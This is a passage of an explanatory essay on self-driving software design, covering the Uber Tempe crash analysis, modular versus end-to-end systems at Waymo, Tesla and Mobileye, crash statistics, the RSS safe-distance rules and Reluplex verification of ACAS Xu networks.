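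Uber changed its software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes, and so that the software allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and raised to 20 the limit on how quickly braking can build up. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

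Investigators could trace the failure to within tenths of a second because the modules exchanged labels and paths that people could read. Engineers could then change the faulty rules directly. Uber's system therefore did well on the first test for an intervention point and, judging by the low-speed trials, fairly well on the second. However, much of the damage also happened at this readable interface, where the rule about changed labels discarded information that perception had and prediction needed. Testing the two modules separately might not have revealed this, since each could work as specified.

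The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator rather than the software. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber's weak safety culture contributed. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Under the third test, a second part that supplies the same function is a problem when engineers want to remove a harmful function, but they want that duplication when the function is protective, as emergency braking is.

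### The case for learning the whole task

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, considers the interfaces in a pipeline a basic weakness. qwagrox's *Introduction* reproduces a post in which he calls the one between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Someone has to decide in advance what perception will report, and the planner never receives anything they leave out. In an end-to-end network, training uses steering errors to adjust every part, including the layers that process camera images. If keeping an object's history helps the network drive, it can learn to do so without anyone writing a rule.

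In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy also argues that a network can learn human values from human driving. These values guide choices that Elluswamy calls "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The argument resembles the case for reward models and has a similar weakness, since a network that copies people's driving learns their habits as well as their values.

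Drawing on the bitter lesson, George Hotz (geohot), founder of the driver-assistance company comma, thinks a self-driving car's code should not mention traffic cones, because people learn about them from experience. But he would write the signal rules for a self-driving train by hand, because that task is simple enough to code and test. On this view, how much structure to write by hand depends on whether engineers can state the task completely, which is harder for city streets than for a railway because streets contain far more situations.

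Waymo opposes pure end-to-end driving but accepts much of this criticism. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. XCON's engineers had similar trouble maintaining their thousands of rules.

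### How Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye build their systems

Waymo now uses a few large networks, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

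Waymo trains the three components together, so its system is end-to-end in one sense. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not its architecture. The components pass each other long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, but they also produce objects, road features and labels that people can read, so engineers can check whether the encoder noticed every pedestrian in a recorded scene.

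Correcting the car through those readable objects may be harder, because the decoder also receives the learned numbers, which could bypass them, as in some concept bottleneck models. However, a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, so its reliability is harder to establish than that of a single line of code.

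Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network that relies on cameras. Elluswamy told a conference that the modular version had been "so much easier to debug", but that writing down human values was too difficult. Tesla has since built tools for interpreting the network and a simulator that generates realistic video in response to the car's actions. The British company Wayve also promotes a single network, but Understanding AI points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and suggests that such companies understate how modular their systems are.

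Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, keeps more of the traditional division between sensing, planning and acting. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for each, and several independent ways of detecting the same object. The company uses learning within these components but keeps some safety rules in fixed code. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (January 2026) reported that the company was adding a slower layer that reasons about context, above the fast layer that computes the car's path. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also recommends a structured design between a pipeline and a pure end-to-end network.

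These companies' systems now differ mainly in how many readable outputs the networks must produce and what checks the final path must pass. None consists solely of written rules or of one opaque network.

### What the safety figures can show

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, and the company reports that they have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has tried the same tools, so it is well placed to judge, but it would also benefit if regulators required the kind of validation it already does.

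Tesla's best-known figures are for a system that a human driver supervises. Electrek reports Tesla's rate as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system switched on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That is an eightfold difference, but Tesla's other figures suggest that much of it has nothing to do with the network. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one collision per 855,000 miles for Teslas that people drive without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and one per 2.2 million miles with them. Although the figures come from slightly different dates, they allow a rough breakdown:

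855,000 / 660,000 ≈ 1.3 (a Tesla instead of an average car)

2.2 million / 855,000 ≈ 2.6 (active safety features)

5.3 million / 2.2 million ≈ 2.4 (the driving system)

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 8. Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the first factor partly reflects the age of the cars, since the US average includes vehicles more than 12 years old. Koopman thinks none of Tesla's headline claims hold up to scrutiny. A letter published by Senator Markey's office also questions them.

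Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence for exemptions from European rules, makes a fairer comparison. It reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. But this compares a driver supervising a network with a driver alone. The supervising driver may prevent crashes that the network would have caused, and drivers may use the system more on easy roads.

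Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's would reveal little about architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, operate in selected cities, and have no supervising driver. The companies also count different kinds of crash. Isolating the effect of architecture would require testing a modular and an end-to-end system in identical cars, with the same sensors and training data, on the same roads.

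Even that experiment would need an enormous amount of driving to detect differences in rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at one per million hours of human driving, which is about 30 million miles. A car with exactly that risk would still have a 37% chance of completing a million hours without a fatal accident:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

For a risk a thousand times smaller, the required distance rises to about 30 billion miles. They add that any change to the planning software restarts the count, because even one new line of code might introduce a failure. Retraining an end-to-end network also restarts the count.

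### A safe distance in code

Since driving alone cannot provide such evidence, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed written rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules apply to any planner, including a trained network. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though it could still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't prevent others from hitting it.

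The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the rules expect while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and b_max is the hardest the front car will brake.

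Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 metres per second squared, b_min be 4 and b_max be 8. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 4 metres per second squared or more, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this cannot hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof for movement along a lane.

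Like guaranteed safe AI, RSS can prove safety only within its model of the world, which includes assumptions about braking. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, the required gap rises from 40.4 to 45.4 metres, and a car that kept the smaller gap might crash. Engineers could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but that would raise the gap to 65.4 metres and disrupt traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values.

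RSS also works well on busy roads. The software calculates a limit on acceleration for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one. This works only because the designers chose compatible rules. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the first car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The software would then have to consider all the cars together, which takes much more computation.

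The RSS formula gets its positions and speeds from the perception system. In Tempe, the software detected the woman's approximate position but lost track of her movement each time it changed her label. An RSS check that relied on those tracks would have inherited the error. A check outside the planner protects against a bad plan, but it needs its own source of information to protect against bad perception. This is one reason Mobileye uses several independent ways of sensing the same object.

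### Networks that advise aircraft

Some networks are small enough for engineers to prove things about them. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The developers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large enough to be a problem on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained networks to reproduce the table.

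In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied a prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds) and scores each possible piece of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers, which makes about 13,300 parameters if the neurons are spread evenly.

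Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice between the points they tested. Katz and colleagues therefore searched a chosen range of inputs for any that would violate a stated property. If there are none, the property holds throughout that range.

The difficulty comes from the neurons' activation function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces negative ones with zero (the neuron is "off"). If the researchers knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to linear equations that standard software can solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex allows neurons to violate the max rule temporarily during the search for a solution, then repairs the violations. It tries a neuron's on and off cases separately only after repairing that neuron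 repeatedly. Settling about a tenth of the neurons this way was often enough to determine the rest.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | Holds for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Holds for 1; fails for 35 |
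| The network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Holds for all |
| Advice is consistent in a certain region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Holds |
| The network never advises a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in time |
| After "weak left", with the aircraft far apart in height, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails |

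The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The specified property was at fault because it had not allowed for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The last failure was a real disagreement with the original table. Developers had also seen it in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining. Most trained networks have no such table, so their developers would find it harder to tell a faulty network from a faulty specification.

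The division into 45 networks also makes later updates easier to verify. A proof applies only to a network's exact parameters, so retraining one network invalidates the proofs about it but not those about the other 44. With one large network, developers would have to repeat every proof after every update.

The results have two important limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not give a full guarantee. They also proved properties of the advice but did not prove that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

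### How far verification reaches

Katz and colleagues showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, so the time required may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Checking the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computation, even though the networks were tiny. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks. Other verifiers avoid much of the case-by-case search by calculating upper and lower limits for every neuron over a range of inputs. One of them, α,β-CROWN, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but it is usually used to prove narrow properties, such as that very small changes to one picture will not change its label. Kimi K3 is hundreds of thousands of times larger than these image networks.

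Even a faster verifier can only check properties that engineers can define precisely in terms of the network's input. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of numbers. An end-to-end driving network receives millions of pixels, and nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels contain a pedestrian, so "brakes for pedestrians" has no such definition. If a system reports objects, distances and speeds at an intermediate stage, engineers can define the property in those terms. They can then prove that the code after that stage responds correctly, as with RSS, and test separately how often the reports are wrong.
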